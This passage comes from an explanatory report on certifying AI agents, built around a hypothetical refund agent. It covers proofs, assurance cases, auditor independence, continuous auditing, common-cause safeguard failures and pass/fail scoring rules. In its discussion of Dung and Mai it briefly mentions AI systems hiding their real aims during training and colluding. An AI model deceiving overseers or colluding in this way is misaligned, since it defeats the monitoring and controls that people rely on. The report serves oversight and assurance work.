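No such certifier can exist, because we can build a refund agent around any computer program. The agent pays refunds correctly while it runs the program in the background. If the program ever finishes, the agent starts paying refunds to the wrong people. The agent therefore keeps its goal forever if and only if the program never finishes, so the ideal certifier could determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

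A committee of certifiers would not help, because a single program could run all of them and combine their answers. But the theorem excludes only a certifier that meets every part of the description. Li and colleagues list several ways to ask for less:

- The certificate can cover a fixed period, such as the next 1,000 steps.
- The certifier can accept only systems of a restricted kind.
- It can answer "don't know" when it cannot reach a verdict.
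- It can give a probability instead of a guarantee.
- A separate controller can intervene and change what the system does next.

The proof also assumes that systems have unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Finite memory makes verification little easier in practice, because a real agent still has far too many possible states to check one by one.

The retailer's payment server is restricted enough that an assessor can prove things about it. The proof has to show that every path to the payment company passes through the comparison with $200. The description of the server used in the proof also has to match the real server. If it leaves out a payment key, someone could use that key to bypass the comparison, even if the proof has no errors.

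### When a safe system still cannot earn a certificate

Proofs can also fail for systems that behave safely. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) studies software that, like the payment server, intercepts an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. The paper assumes a finite number of possible situations, some of which look identical to the software. The software can guarantee safety only if each set of identical-looking situations has at least one response that is safe in all of them.

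Suppose the server sends a refund request to the payment company and gets the reply "request received". The payment may have gone through or failed. Trying again could pay the customer twice, while marking the case as finished could leave the customer with nothing. Waiting is safe either way, but the server could wait forever. To finish the job and confirm that it is finished, the server needs a way to check whether the money moved.

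Zhong and Zhu tested this with a language model making a series of updates. They ran 450 episodes under each of four arrangements and compared the 428 in which the model's proposals stayed within the assumed range.

| Arrangement | Unsafe episodes | Episodes completed | Completion verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information, powers and checks | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| No information about which backend was in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
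| Restricted power to choose a backend | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| No check on whether updates took effect | 0 | 410 | Not certifiable |

In the last arrangement, the system did the work in 410 episodes, but nobody could certify that it had. A condition that was usually unnecessary for making the system work was still necessary for knowing that it had worked. In the second arrangement, the system stayed safe by doing nothing, so a buyer would learn little about its usefulness from a safety certificate.

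The table leaves out 22 episodes per arrangement, about 5%, in which the model made a proposal outside the assumed range. Zhong and Zhu say that all their guarantees depend on their assumptions, and a real assessor would have to deal with those cases.

They also prove that an oversimplified description can prevent an assessor from certifying an agent that meets the requirement. Suppose the refund agent proposes a payment only after it has read a receipt for the returned goods. If the assessor's description includes the order but omits whether the agent has read the receipt, it has to allow for payments proposed without that step. The assessor then can't prove that the agent never proposes such payments, even though it never does. Before concluding that the agent is unsafe, the assessor should check whether a more detailed description would make the proof succeed.

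### Putting tests and proofs into an assurance case

No single test or proof covers everything that the refund agent's certificate needs to claim. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence. For the claim that the agent cannot pay out more than $5,000 in any 24 hours, it might include the following parts:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the payment server | Network settings, and the test with the server switched off |
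| The server refuses any request that would exceed the total | A proof about its code, and tests with simultaneous requests |
| The agent cannot change the limit | A list of who can edit the settings |
| No other program pays refunds from the account | The bank's list of authorised connections |

The table helps an outsider find weaknesses. Someone who notices that the server's total resets at midnight has found a reason the argument fails, even if all the evidence is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call such reasons defeaters. They want assessors to search for defeaters and to accept a case only when no remaining doubt could plausibly change the decision. This guards against bias, because the developer usually writes the assurance case and has an incentive to look for supporting evidence.

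Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this thinking to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They consider it infeasible to understand the behaviour of AI components well enough for critical uses, so they recommend relying on those components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards. The case above follows that approach because none of its four supporting claims depends on the agent's judgement. A claim that the agent pays the right customers would depend heavily on that judgement, and evidence for it would have to come mostly from tests.

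An assurance case still requires some trust. An outsider who can read its argument but not the server's code relies on whoever checked the proof, and so needs to know who that was and what they stood to gain.

### Whether the verifier is independent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, runs its technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to certified companies. The vendor chooses the accredited auditor who collects the evidence and writes the report. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies inflated some ratings. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a similar reason to be lenient.

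AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious argument, since an insurer that certifies bad agents should eventually pay for the losses, whereas a credit rating agency could collect its fee and leave the losses to investors.

How well this works depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC earned commission on policies while another insurer carried the losses, AIUC would lose future business over a bad certificate but would not pay the full claim. Even an insurer that pays every claim can profit from a risky customer. Suppose certifying a doubtful agent brings in $60,000 in fees and premiums and adds $40,000 in expected claims. The insurer would expect to gain $20,000 by issuing the certificate, although a buyer who relied on it might strongly object.

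Insurers also pay only for losses that lead to claims. If the refund agent wrongly turned down customers, most of them would complain or give up, and the insurer might never pay anything. The insurer therefore has a stronger incentive to verify that the agent does not overpay than to verify that it treats customers fairly.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the standard and the insurance as separate offerings, since companies can choose whether to buy the insurance after certification. But the same company, AIUC, has an interest in both. AIUC does check its auditors. Sensiba, for example, received provisional accreditation while AIUC was conducting a witness audit, which involves watching the auditor at work. However, no outside organisation oversees AIUC as the accrediting body.

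An accreditation body can oversee certifiers of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), used by the Indian accreditation body NABCB to review certifiers, requires them to prevent commercial and financial pressures from compromising their impartiality. This rule doesn't make a certifier impartial, and its customers still pay its fees, but an outsider can complain to the accreditation body, which can withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

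None of this shows that AIUC has issued a bad certificate. A buyer could look for evidence for or against the certificates by asking how many applicants fail, whether another firm can repeat the tests, and how often certified agents lead to insurance claims.

### Checking that the certified agent is still the one running

A sound assessment loses value when the agent changes. ICA schedules quarterly reviews and requires a new assessment after a material change. AIUC-1's quarterly retests involve thousands of simulations, according to LRQA, which offers services related to the standard. A fault that appeared the day after a quarterly test could last about 90 days, and the refund agent, with its limit of $5,000 a day, could lose about $450,000 before the next test.

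Waiting for the retailer to report changes is risky because the retailer may not know about them. Any listed change voids Zhou's credential, but for a closed model the credential records only public details, such as the model's name and version. Zhou acknowledges that a provider could alter the model without changing the credential. Regular replays might reveal the difference if the model's outputs are consistent enough to compare.

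The European standards body ETSI sets out a method for conformity assessment based on continuous auditing in its technical specification TS 104 008. Assessors turn each requirement into something software can measure, collect the measurements while the system runs, and repeat the assessment regularly or when something changes. For the refund agent, the software could compare the log with the bank's payments every hour, try a refund of $201 every night, and run a set of test emails whenever the model or prompt changes.

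Continuous auditing shortens the time that a fault can go unnoticed, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to show a low failure rate. If the provider replaced the model every month, showing a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 new tests each month, all successful. Older results would still support claims about the payment server if it had not changed. An assessor can save a lot of work by recording which evidence depends on which component.

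Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A daily test with a 1% chance of a false alarm has a 97% chance of producing at least one in a year. If each alarm suspended the certificate automatically, the retailer would soon want to loosen the test. A second test on fresh cases could confirm the problem before any suspension, while the payment server temporarily applied a lower limit.

The source of the measurements matters as much as their frequency. If the retailer collects them and sends only the results, outsiders still have to trust the retailer, even if it reports every hour instead of once a year. The bank could send its payment list directly to the assessor, and the assessor could submit test emails that the agent cannot distinguish from real ones. Both would require the retailer's permission, which could be a condition of keeping the certificate.

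## Working out which conditions can stand in for others

The tests show that the refund agent's payment limits hold and its log is nearly complete, but also that nobody can take back a payment and only the retailer holds the log. Whether the strengths make up for the gaps depends on how the controls work together. Reliability engineers have long had ways to analyse this.

### Series and parallel

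Parts are in series if all of them have to work. To notice a refund that is missing from the log, the retailer needs the bank's list, a program that compares the list with the log, and an employee who reads the program's reports. Suppose the list and the program each work 99% of the time, and the employee reads only half of the reports. If these parts fail independently, the retailer notices 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 49%, of the missing refunds. A perfect comparison program would raise this to only 49.5%.

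Parts are in parallel if one working part is enough. For example, a false claim for a broken television fails if the agent spots it or if the warehouse reports that no television came back. If each misses one false claim in 100, independently of the other, together they miss only one in 10,000.

A control in series is necessary for its purpose because nothing else does its job, whereas a control in parallel has a substitute. Real systems contain both, so an assessor needs a method for identifying which controls have substitutes.

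### Finding the combinations that allow harm

A cut set is a group of controls that allows a particular harm if all of them are missing. It is minimal if restoring any one of them would prevent the harm. For example, a retailer might rely on three controls to stop a $300 refund from leaving its account. The payment server rejects refunds above $200, the agent can reach the payment company only through that server, and the payment company also rejects refunds above $200 from the account.

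| Missing controls | Can a $300 refund leave? | Minimal cut set? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | No | No |
| Server's limit and the single route | No | No |
| Server's limit and the payment company's limit | Yes | Yes |
| Single route and the payment company's limit | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Yes | No, because two are enough |

The server's limit is useless if the agent can take another route, so it works only in combination with the single route. Either this pair or the payment company's limit is enough. None of the three controls is therefore necessary on its own, and the assessor could accept a system that lacks any one of them.

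If the payment company offers no such limit, the minimal cut sets become the server's limit alone and the single route alone, so both controls become necessary. An assessor therefore can't say whether a condition is necessary without naming the harm and listing the other controls. Zhou applies similar reasoning to a list of attacks by counting how many each missing requirement leaves open.

Each added control doubles the number of possible combinations of present and absent controls. Three controls have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so for larger systems the assessor would need software to search them.

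### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Zhou proves that if agents pass work along a chain and one of them cannot be verified, nobody can trace the output of any later agent back to the person or organisation that started the work.

Suppose five agents handle a claim in turn: one reads the email, one translates it, one summarises it, one checks the claim and one pays the refund. Nobody can verify the translator, so replaying the later agents shows only that they faithfully handled a translation that may be wrong. Four of the five agents are verifiable, but that 80% score doesn't help anyone judge whether the payment was right. If the refund agent were the only unverifiable one, the verifier could still trace the work of the other four.

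Missing records have a similar effect, because replay depends on them. A verifier can trace the chain only as far as the first unverifiable agent or the first missing record, whichever comes earlier. Perfect records therefore do not compensate for an unverifiable translator.

The theorem leaves room for substitutes. Zhou lets an operator restore verification after a weak agent by adding a checkpoint, such as a person who reviews the translation, secure hardware that confirms which program ran, or a second run of the same step. These options are in parallel, although the requirement they satisfy is in series. Zhou also lets a chain with a gap continue if the record marks the gap and later agents lose some authority.

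The theorem concerns where an output came from, so it doesn't show that the payment is wrong either. An assessor can sometimes check the result directly. If the warehouse confirms that the customer returned a broken television worth $180, the retailer has good reason to pay $180 even if nobody can verify the translator.

### What a shared cause does to three safeguards

Suppose three safeguards run in parallel and each misses one harmful event in 100. If they miss events independently, one harmful event in a million gets past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001).

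Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as an error in an order database that they all read. This shared cause makes all three miss one event in 1,000. Each safeguard also misses about nine events in 1,000 for independent reasons, and the probability that all three do so on the same event is only about 0.009³, or 0.0000007. The total probability that all three miss an event is about 0.0010007.

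| Safeguards in parallel | Missed per million, all independent | Missed per million, 1% of misses shared | Missed per million, 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| Three | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |

If 10% of misses are shared, removing the third safeguard raises the number of missed events by only 8%. An applicant could fairly argue that a certifier should not refuse the system for lacking a safeguard that adds so little. But even the full set misses about 1,000 times as many events as it would if the safeguards failed independently.

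Reducing the overlap in what safeguards miss helps more than adding another safeguard. Two safeguards that share 5% of their misses would let through about 590 events per million, compared with 1,001 for three that share 10%. The assessor therefore needs to know what fraction of their misses the safeguards share, which is hard to estimate without watching them fail.

### Programs that failed together

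Separately written versions of the same program can also back each other up, with a majority vote deciding the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

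Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

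Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. At least two missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately go wrong in the same places.

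Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson had originally written that voting might still work, though less well than multiplying the failure rates would predict.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing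 the model or the language did not eliminate these shared failures.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. However, one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but left a common one almost untouched, so the groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average and never more than 419.

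For the refund agent, this suggests that with three AI reviewers from different companies, two would often outvote the third's isolated mistake. The reviewers would help much less if all three misread a badly worded refund policy in the same way. A different kind of check, such as weighing the returned parcel, is less likely to share that error. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept AI components as guards over other AI components, but they want simpler systems to guard those guards, ending with conventional engineering.

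### How chemical plants test for independence

Chemical engineers use layers of protection analysis to decide when a safeguard deserves separate credit. The analysis estimates how often something goes wrong, how likely each safeguard is to fail when needed, and how serious the result would be. The method became popular after a 2001 book from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, according to AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*.

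AIChE's *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* explains that a safeguard must be effective, independent and auditable to count as an independent protection layer. According to The Petro Solutions' *Rules for Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an independent safeguard must not depend on whatever started the accident or share components with another layer that the engineers have already counted.

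Fuel tanks show why both parts matter. If a gauge sticks while a tank is filling, an alarm that relies on the same gauge won't sound. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators recommended automatic overfill protection that was "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge, according to a draft paper by UKOPA (2008), a pipeline operators' association.

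An assessor could apply the same test to three of the retailer's safeguards, using two scenarios. In the first, a customer tricks the agent by email into paying a series of false claims. In the second, a fault in the order database sends many customers' refunds to strangers' cards.

| Safeguard | Counts against false claims? | Counts against the database fault? |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the agent's model reviews each refund | No, the same email may trick it | No, it reads the same database |
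| The payment server limits each customer to $400 in 30 days | Yes | No, the losses fall on many customers |
| The warehouse confirms each return before payment | Yes | No, the returns are genuine |

The retailer has two useful layers against false claims and none against the database fault, although it might tell an insurer that it has three. Primatech, a consultancy, similarly warns that a safeguard may qualify for one hazard but not another, and that people often get this wrong.

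Once the safeguards qualify, engineers multiply the frequency of attempts by each safeguard's probability of failure. Suppose customers attempt a series of false claims four times a year, the $400 limit fails once in 100 attempts and the warehouse check fails once in ten. An attempt would then be expected to succeed 4 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years. Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* describes such results as correct only to an order of magnitude, and then only if the engineers have followed the rules. Those rules help engineers find components that the safeguards share, but an inspector can't trace a mistaken assumption shared by two designers the way they can trace a wire or pipe.

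### Shared weaknesses in AI training methods

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) look for this kind of overlap among seven methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They check each method against seven conditions that might make it fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, systems that hide their real aims during training, or systems that collude.

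Several popular methods have nearly the same weaknesses. One trains a model on ratings from another AI system, and a second trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai rate both as threatened by the same six conditions. By contrast, only one condition clearly threatens both AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts patterns inside a model that are linked to concepts such as honesty. That condition is training that works in familiar situations but leads to dangerous behaviour in new ones, and it threatens six of the seven methods.

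Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails differently from the others to one that fails less often. Methods that share a cause of failure are more likely to fail together, but Dung and Mai's ratings don't measure how often this would happen. They show only that methods with a shared weakness each have a real chance of failing under that condition. The ratings also rest on judgement, which Dung and Mai call exploratory. For example, they rate a method called iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion in their table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

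They leave out monitoring and outside controls, which they consider promising because these measures work so differently. The payment server's $200 limit is one such control, since it would hold even if every method used to train the refund agent had failed.

### Trading a payment limit against faster detection

The refund agent's daily limit and the retailer's checks are neither purely in series nor purely in parallel, because each can be stronger or weaker. If a fault makes the agent pay wrongly up to its limit every day, the largest possible loss is

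loss = daily limit × days until someone detects the fault and stops the agent

With a daily limit of $5,000, the retailer could lose up to $5,000 if it stops the fault within a day, and up to $300,000 if it takes 60 days. Suppose the retailer can afford to lose at most $10,000. The last column shows the daily limit it would need to stay within that amount.

| Days until detection | Largest loss with a $5,000 limit | Daily limit that keeps the loss to $10,000 |
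|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | $500 |
| 60 | $300,000 | $167 |
| 365 | $1.8 million | $27 |
| Never | No maximum | None above zero |

A tighter limit can make up for slower detection, but it also makes the agent less useful. With 60 days to detection, the agent could not pay even one $200 refund. At 6,000 refunds a quarter, it makes about 66 a day, so a daily limit of $500 would block many of them unless the average refund was below $8. The weekly limit of $10,000 from the earlier list of running totals would restrict the agent less and still reduce the 60-day loss from $300,000 to $90,000.

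No daily limit above zero can make up for never detecting the fault, because losses of even $27 a day eventually exceed any sum. Fast detection can't replace the limit either, because without one the agent could empty the account within minutes. If the retailer could detect every wrong refund before the money left, it would no longer need the limit, but such a check would itself be a bound on the agent's actions. The retailer can therefore weaken one condition somewhat if it strengthens the other, but it needs both.

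A prepaid account is a partial exception. If the agent can draw on $10,000 and nobody adds more, it can't lose more than $10,000, even if nobody checks. But the agent stops working when the money runs out, and if someone refills the account without looking at where the money went, another $10,000 is at risk.

The formula also helps with the agent's two gaps. If the retailer could recall half of the wrong payments, its largest loss would halve. Recalling payments can therefore stand in for somewhat faster checks or a tighter limit, and the retailer can do without it if the limit and the checks keep the loss small enough.

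The retailer's sole control of the log affects outsiders more than it affects the retailer. The retailer may find a fault the next morning, but an insurer that sees the evidence only at an annual assessment has to allow for a fault that runs for 365 days and costs $1.8 million. If the bank sent its payment list directly to the insurer each day, the insurer could spot a sudden rise in refunds much sooner.

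### Where the loss calculation fails

The calculation treats the limit and the detection time as separate, but changing the limit can change the detection time. Suppose an employee investigates whenever the day's refunds exceed the usual total by $1,000. A fault that wastes $5,000 a day triggers an investigation on the first day. If the retailer lowers the limit so that a fault can waste only $500 a day, the employee never investigates, and the possible loss grows from $5,000 to an unlimited amount.

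Detection also rarely takes a fixed number of days. If a daily check has a 5% chance of finding the fault, detection takes 20 days on average, for an average loss of $100,000. A certifier that looks only at the average would miss the roughly 5% chance of the fault surviving 58 checks and costing at least $290,000.

The limit and the check can also fail together. An administrator who can raise the limit and silence the alerts can remove both protections, and so can a thief with the administrator's password. The retailer could reduce this risk by having the payment company set one limit and the bank send one alert, both outside the administrator's control.

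Finally, the formula applies only to harm that adds up steadily and can be measured in money, so it cannot be used for an email that reveals a customer's address.

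## Choosing the rule for passing or failing

A certifier can't settle every gap with a loss calculation, so it needs a rule for combining the results for all the conditions into one decision. Suppose an assessor scores the refund agent at 95% for observability, 95% for bounding and 20% for independent verification. The verification score is low because only the retailer holds the log. Whether the agent passes depends on how the certifier combines the three scores.

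### The rules as formulas

Let s1 to sn be a system's scores on n conditions, each between 0 and 1. Under a conjunctive rule with the same pass mark c for every condition, the system passes only if its lowest score reaches the mark:

min(s1, ..., sn) ≥ c

Under a compensatory rule, the certifier gives each condition a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and compares the weighted mean with a pass mark m:

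w1·s1 + ... + wn·sn ≥ m

A mixed rule requires the weighted mean to reach m and every score to reach a floor, f, which is lower than m. A high score on one condition can then offset a low score on another only if the low score reaches the floor.

With equal weights, the refund agent's mean score is 70% and its lowest score is 20%. If the pass mark is 70%, the agent passes under the compensatory rule and fails under the conjunctive rule. It also fails under a mixed rule with any floor above 20%.

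The mean depends on the weights as well as the scores. If observability and bounding counted for 40% each and verification for 20%, the agent's mean would rise to 80% without any change in the agent. A certifier should therefore fix the weights and pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could choose them so that a paying customer passes.

A weighted mean also assumes that points gained on one condition can offset points lost on another at a constant rate, but no payment limit above zero makes up for never detecting a fault. Multiplying scores can represent this dependence better than adding them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a simple measure of how well people supervise an AI system when no better measure is available. Suppose the retailer's checks cover every refund and detect every wrong one, but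 the retailer recovers only 20% of the wrong payments. The mean of the three rates is 73%, while the product is 20%, the share of wrong payments that the retailer recovers.

### When the weakest condition decides the outcome

Suppose there are seven ways to trick the refund agent into a wrong payment, each with its own control. Six of the controls stop 99% of attempts and the seventh stops 40%, so the mean is 90.6%.

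If the attempts are accidents spread evenly over the seven routes, 9.4% of them succeed, which is 1 minus the mean. An attacker who knows which route is weakest will use it and succeed 60% of the time, which is 1 minus the minimum. An attacker who doesn't know this but tries each route once has a 62% chance of at least one success. Improving the six strong controls from 99% to 99.9% would raise the mean to 91.3% but not change the informed attacker's success rate.

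Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and it is the best argument for a conjunctive rule. The argument applies to controls on different routes, because the attacker can choose between them, but not to safeguards on the same route, because the attacker has to get past them all. If three independent safeguards on one route stop 99%, 99% and 40% of attempts, only 0.006% succeed. A certifier who required at least 90% from each would refuse this system because of its third safeguard, even though only 0.01% of attempts would succeed without that safeguard. The certifier therefore has to know which controls are on the same route before comparing their scores.

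A high average can hide a missing control, which can cause harm even without an attacker. An agent that scores 100% on six conditions and zero on the seventh averages 86%. If the seventh condition is a limit on payments, an ordinary software fault could empty the retailer's account.

### How often imperfect tests give the wrong result

The case against a conjunctive rule is that each extra test is another chance to wrongly refuse a sound system. Suppose each test wrongly fails a sound control 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. A sound system then passes seven tests with probability 0.95^7, or about 70%, so the certifier refuses about 30% of sound systems.

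Suppose a system lacks one control, and the test for that control detects its absence 90% of the time. The system passes if that test misses it and the other six tests give correct results. The probability is 0.1 × 0.95^6, or about 7%.

| Conditions tested | Sound systems refused | Systems lacking one control that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 9.0% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 7.4% |
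| 10 | 40.1% | 6.3% |
| 44 | 89.5% | 1.1% |

The figure 10 is the total number of ICA's layers and constraints, and 44 is the number of objectives on the Safety Critical Systems Club's list. The last column improves as the list grows only because the extra tests sometimes reject the defective system by wrongly failing it on something else. They do not examine the missing control.

If the wrong failures share a cause, such as a badly configured test account, the certifier refuses fewer sound systems. In the extreme case, it refuses only 5% of sound systems, because all seven tests wrongly fail the same ones.

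To refuse fewer sound systems, the certifier can let applicants retake a failed test once, run every test three times and go by the majority, or accept any system that passes six of the seven tests. The next table compares these options for 1,000 applicants, of which 900 are sound and 100 lack one control, on the assumption that errors in repeated tests are independent.

| Procedure | Sound systems refused | Systems lacking one control that pass | Wrong certificates among all those issued |
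|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all seven tests | 30.2% | 7.4% | 7 of 636 |
| Pass all seven, with one retake of each | 1.7% | 18.7% | 19 of 903 |
| Pass all seven, by majority of three runs | 5.0% | 2.7% | 3 of 858 |
| Pass any six of the seven | 4.4% | 75.8% | 76 of 936 |

Accepting six passes out of seven refuses slightly fewer sound systems than running each test three times, but it certifies three-quarters of the systems that lack a control. This is because a system with one missing control usually fails exactly one test, which the rule allows. Compared with requiring all seven passes, accepting six certifies about 232 more sound systems and 68 more defective ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong certificate does less than 3.4 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

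Retakes involve the same tradeoff to a lesser degree, because a second attempt also gives a defective system another chance to pass by luck. This is less of a problem if the applicant has to repair something first. Repeating each test costs more but reduces both kinds of error, so a certifier who finds a strict rule too harsh should try to improve the tests before loosening the rule. Repetition doesn't help if the same error occurs every time, as it would if a test misread the refund agent's log format.

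### Why a mean with floors tolerates noisy scores

Examiners who license professionals face the same choice when candidates sit several papers. A doctor with an excellent average may still know nothing about poisoning, which is a reason to require a pass in every paper. But a good candidate who sits seven papers has seven chances to fail one through bad luck, and averaging the marks evens out some of that luck.

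Scores for AI systems are noisy too. Suppose each of seven layer scores contains an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within 5 points of the true value. The error in the mean then has a standard deviation of 5/√7, or about 1.9 points. The next table applies three rules to an evenly good system, with true scores of 85% on every layer, and a lopsided one, with true scores of 90% on six layers and 60% on the seventh.

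| Rule | Evenly good system refused | Lopsided system passed |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer at least 80% | 70% | Almost never |
| Mean at least 80% | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| Mean at least 80%, every layer at least 70% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The strict rule fails most of the evenly good systems, because a single score out of seven that comes out more than 5 points too low is enough to fail a system. Using the mean alone almost always passes the lopsided system. Adding a floor of 70% for each layer catches nearly all the lopsided systems and fails very few more of the good ones, because an 85% layer rarely scores below 70% by chance.

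The mixed rule does so well here because the weak layer is 10 points below the floor and the good layers are 15 points above it. A layer whose true score is 69% would pass the floor about 42% of the time. A floor works well when real systems either have a control or clearly lack it, and much less well when many of them score close to the floor.

### ICA's four checks

The last rule in the table combines the first two of ICA's four checks. Schreck requires all four before the lead assessor may draft a decision:

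- The overall score is at least 80%.
- No layer scores below 70%.
- No finding rated critical remains open.
- No layer has more than two criteria rated non-compliant.

Schreck says that the second check stops strength on six layers from compensating for weakness on one, but this is true only below 70%. The following results apply if the seven layers have equal weight and the system passes the other two checks.

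| Layer scores | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six at 95%, one at 68% | 91.1% | Fail |
| Six at 95%, one at 70% | 91.4% | Pass |
| Seven at 79% | 79.0% | Fail |
| Seven at 81% | 81.0% | Pass |
| Three at 100%, four at 70% | 82.9% | Pass |

The system in the last row passes because three perfect layers make up for four that only just reach the floor. A system that scores 79% on every layer fails, although its weakest layer scores 9 points higher than the weakest layers of the system that passes. ICA therefore uses a mixed rule, in which every layer must reach the floor but strong layers can compensate for those that score between the floor and the overall pass mark.

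The fourth check also allows partial compliance. A system that scored 81% in all seven layers, with two non-compliant criteria in each, would pass with 14 criteria unmet. Whether this can happen depends on the number of criteria in each layer and the marks for each rating, which the ICA paper does not give. The paper names five or six controls per layer, 38 in all. If these were the only criteria, and each scored either full marks or nothing, two failures would bring a layer down to 60% or 67%, below the floor, so the fourth check would never decide a case. Even then, a system could pass with one unmet criterion in every layer, since its mean would be about 81%.

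For the mean to be 80% with 14 criteria unmet, either each layer would need at least ten criteria under this all-or-nothing scoring, or ICA would have to give some marks for criteria it rates non-compliant. Either way, an ICA certificate requires the layers but not full compliance within them.

The rule has to rely mostly on the check on critical findings to separate serious gaps from minor ones. ICA's controls for the tool layer include rate limits and a confirmation step before irreversible actions. An agent could lack both and stay within the allowance of two gaps. To refuse it, the assessor would have to rate one of the gaps critical or find that it breaks one of ICA's three constraints. Schreck does not publish how ICA weighs severity, so an outsider cannot predict which gaps the certifier will accept. Two assessors could also give the same system identical ratings on every criterion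 and still disagree about whether it passes.

Even 100% on every layer would not help the refund agent, because ICA applies its reversibility constraint separately from the checks.

### Criteria that no strength can offset

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, combine a count with absolute exclusions. Their rule helps a team decide whether to use an AI agent for a task or something simpler, so it comes before any question of certification. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

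- Nobody can reliably set out the steps in advance.
- The work involves unstructured material, such as notes and letters.
- The agent has to act across several outside systems.
- People can tell during the work whether it is going well.
- The team can limit the possible harm.
- The agent would beat the simpler method by a margin that the team sets in advance.

Any one of four conditions rules out an agent, however many of these criteria the task meets: a fixed procedure already works well enough, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the designers want several agents only because the arrangement looks neat.

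The exclusions are needed because counting the criteria a task meets gives all six equal weight. Without the exclusions, a task could fail the criterion about limiting harm and still qualify, since five out of six is clearly "most". Arora and colleagues don't say whether four would be enough.

They apply the rule to two invented cases. An agent that reviews software changes meets only two of the six criteria, so they reject it in favour of a simpler tool. A group of agents that prepares patients to leave hospital meets all six, so they approve it. Discharging patients is high-stakes, so the third exclusion, read literally, should have ruled the system out. But their policy forbids the agents to sign discharge orders, send instructions to patients or change standing medication orders. Clinicians keep those decisions. The exclusion makes sense if it covers only the actions that the agents may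 take alone.

The refund agent takes irreversible actions alone, so it would fail even on this narrower reading. A certifier might reasonably prefer a different exclusion, such as "irreversible actions with no acceptable limit on their total harm". An absolute exclusion is useful because nothing else about the system can outweigh it, but that also means nothing else can make up for a mistake in its wording, so the wording needs care.

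Exclusions can also shut out most of the market. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which 23 of 30 deployed agents had no third-party testing. A certifier that required previous outside testing without exception would have rejected all 23, including any that were sound. It would do better to run the missing tests itself and exclude systems only for faults that more evidence could not resolve.

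Arora and colleagues developed their criteria with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried them on real projects. Their most useful idea for a certifier is that a team must commit to a threshold beforehand. Otherwise, the team could call almost any result a success. In the hospital case, the agents have to reduce discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

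### CERT-In's risk tiers and overriding triggers

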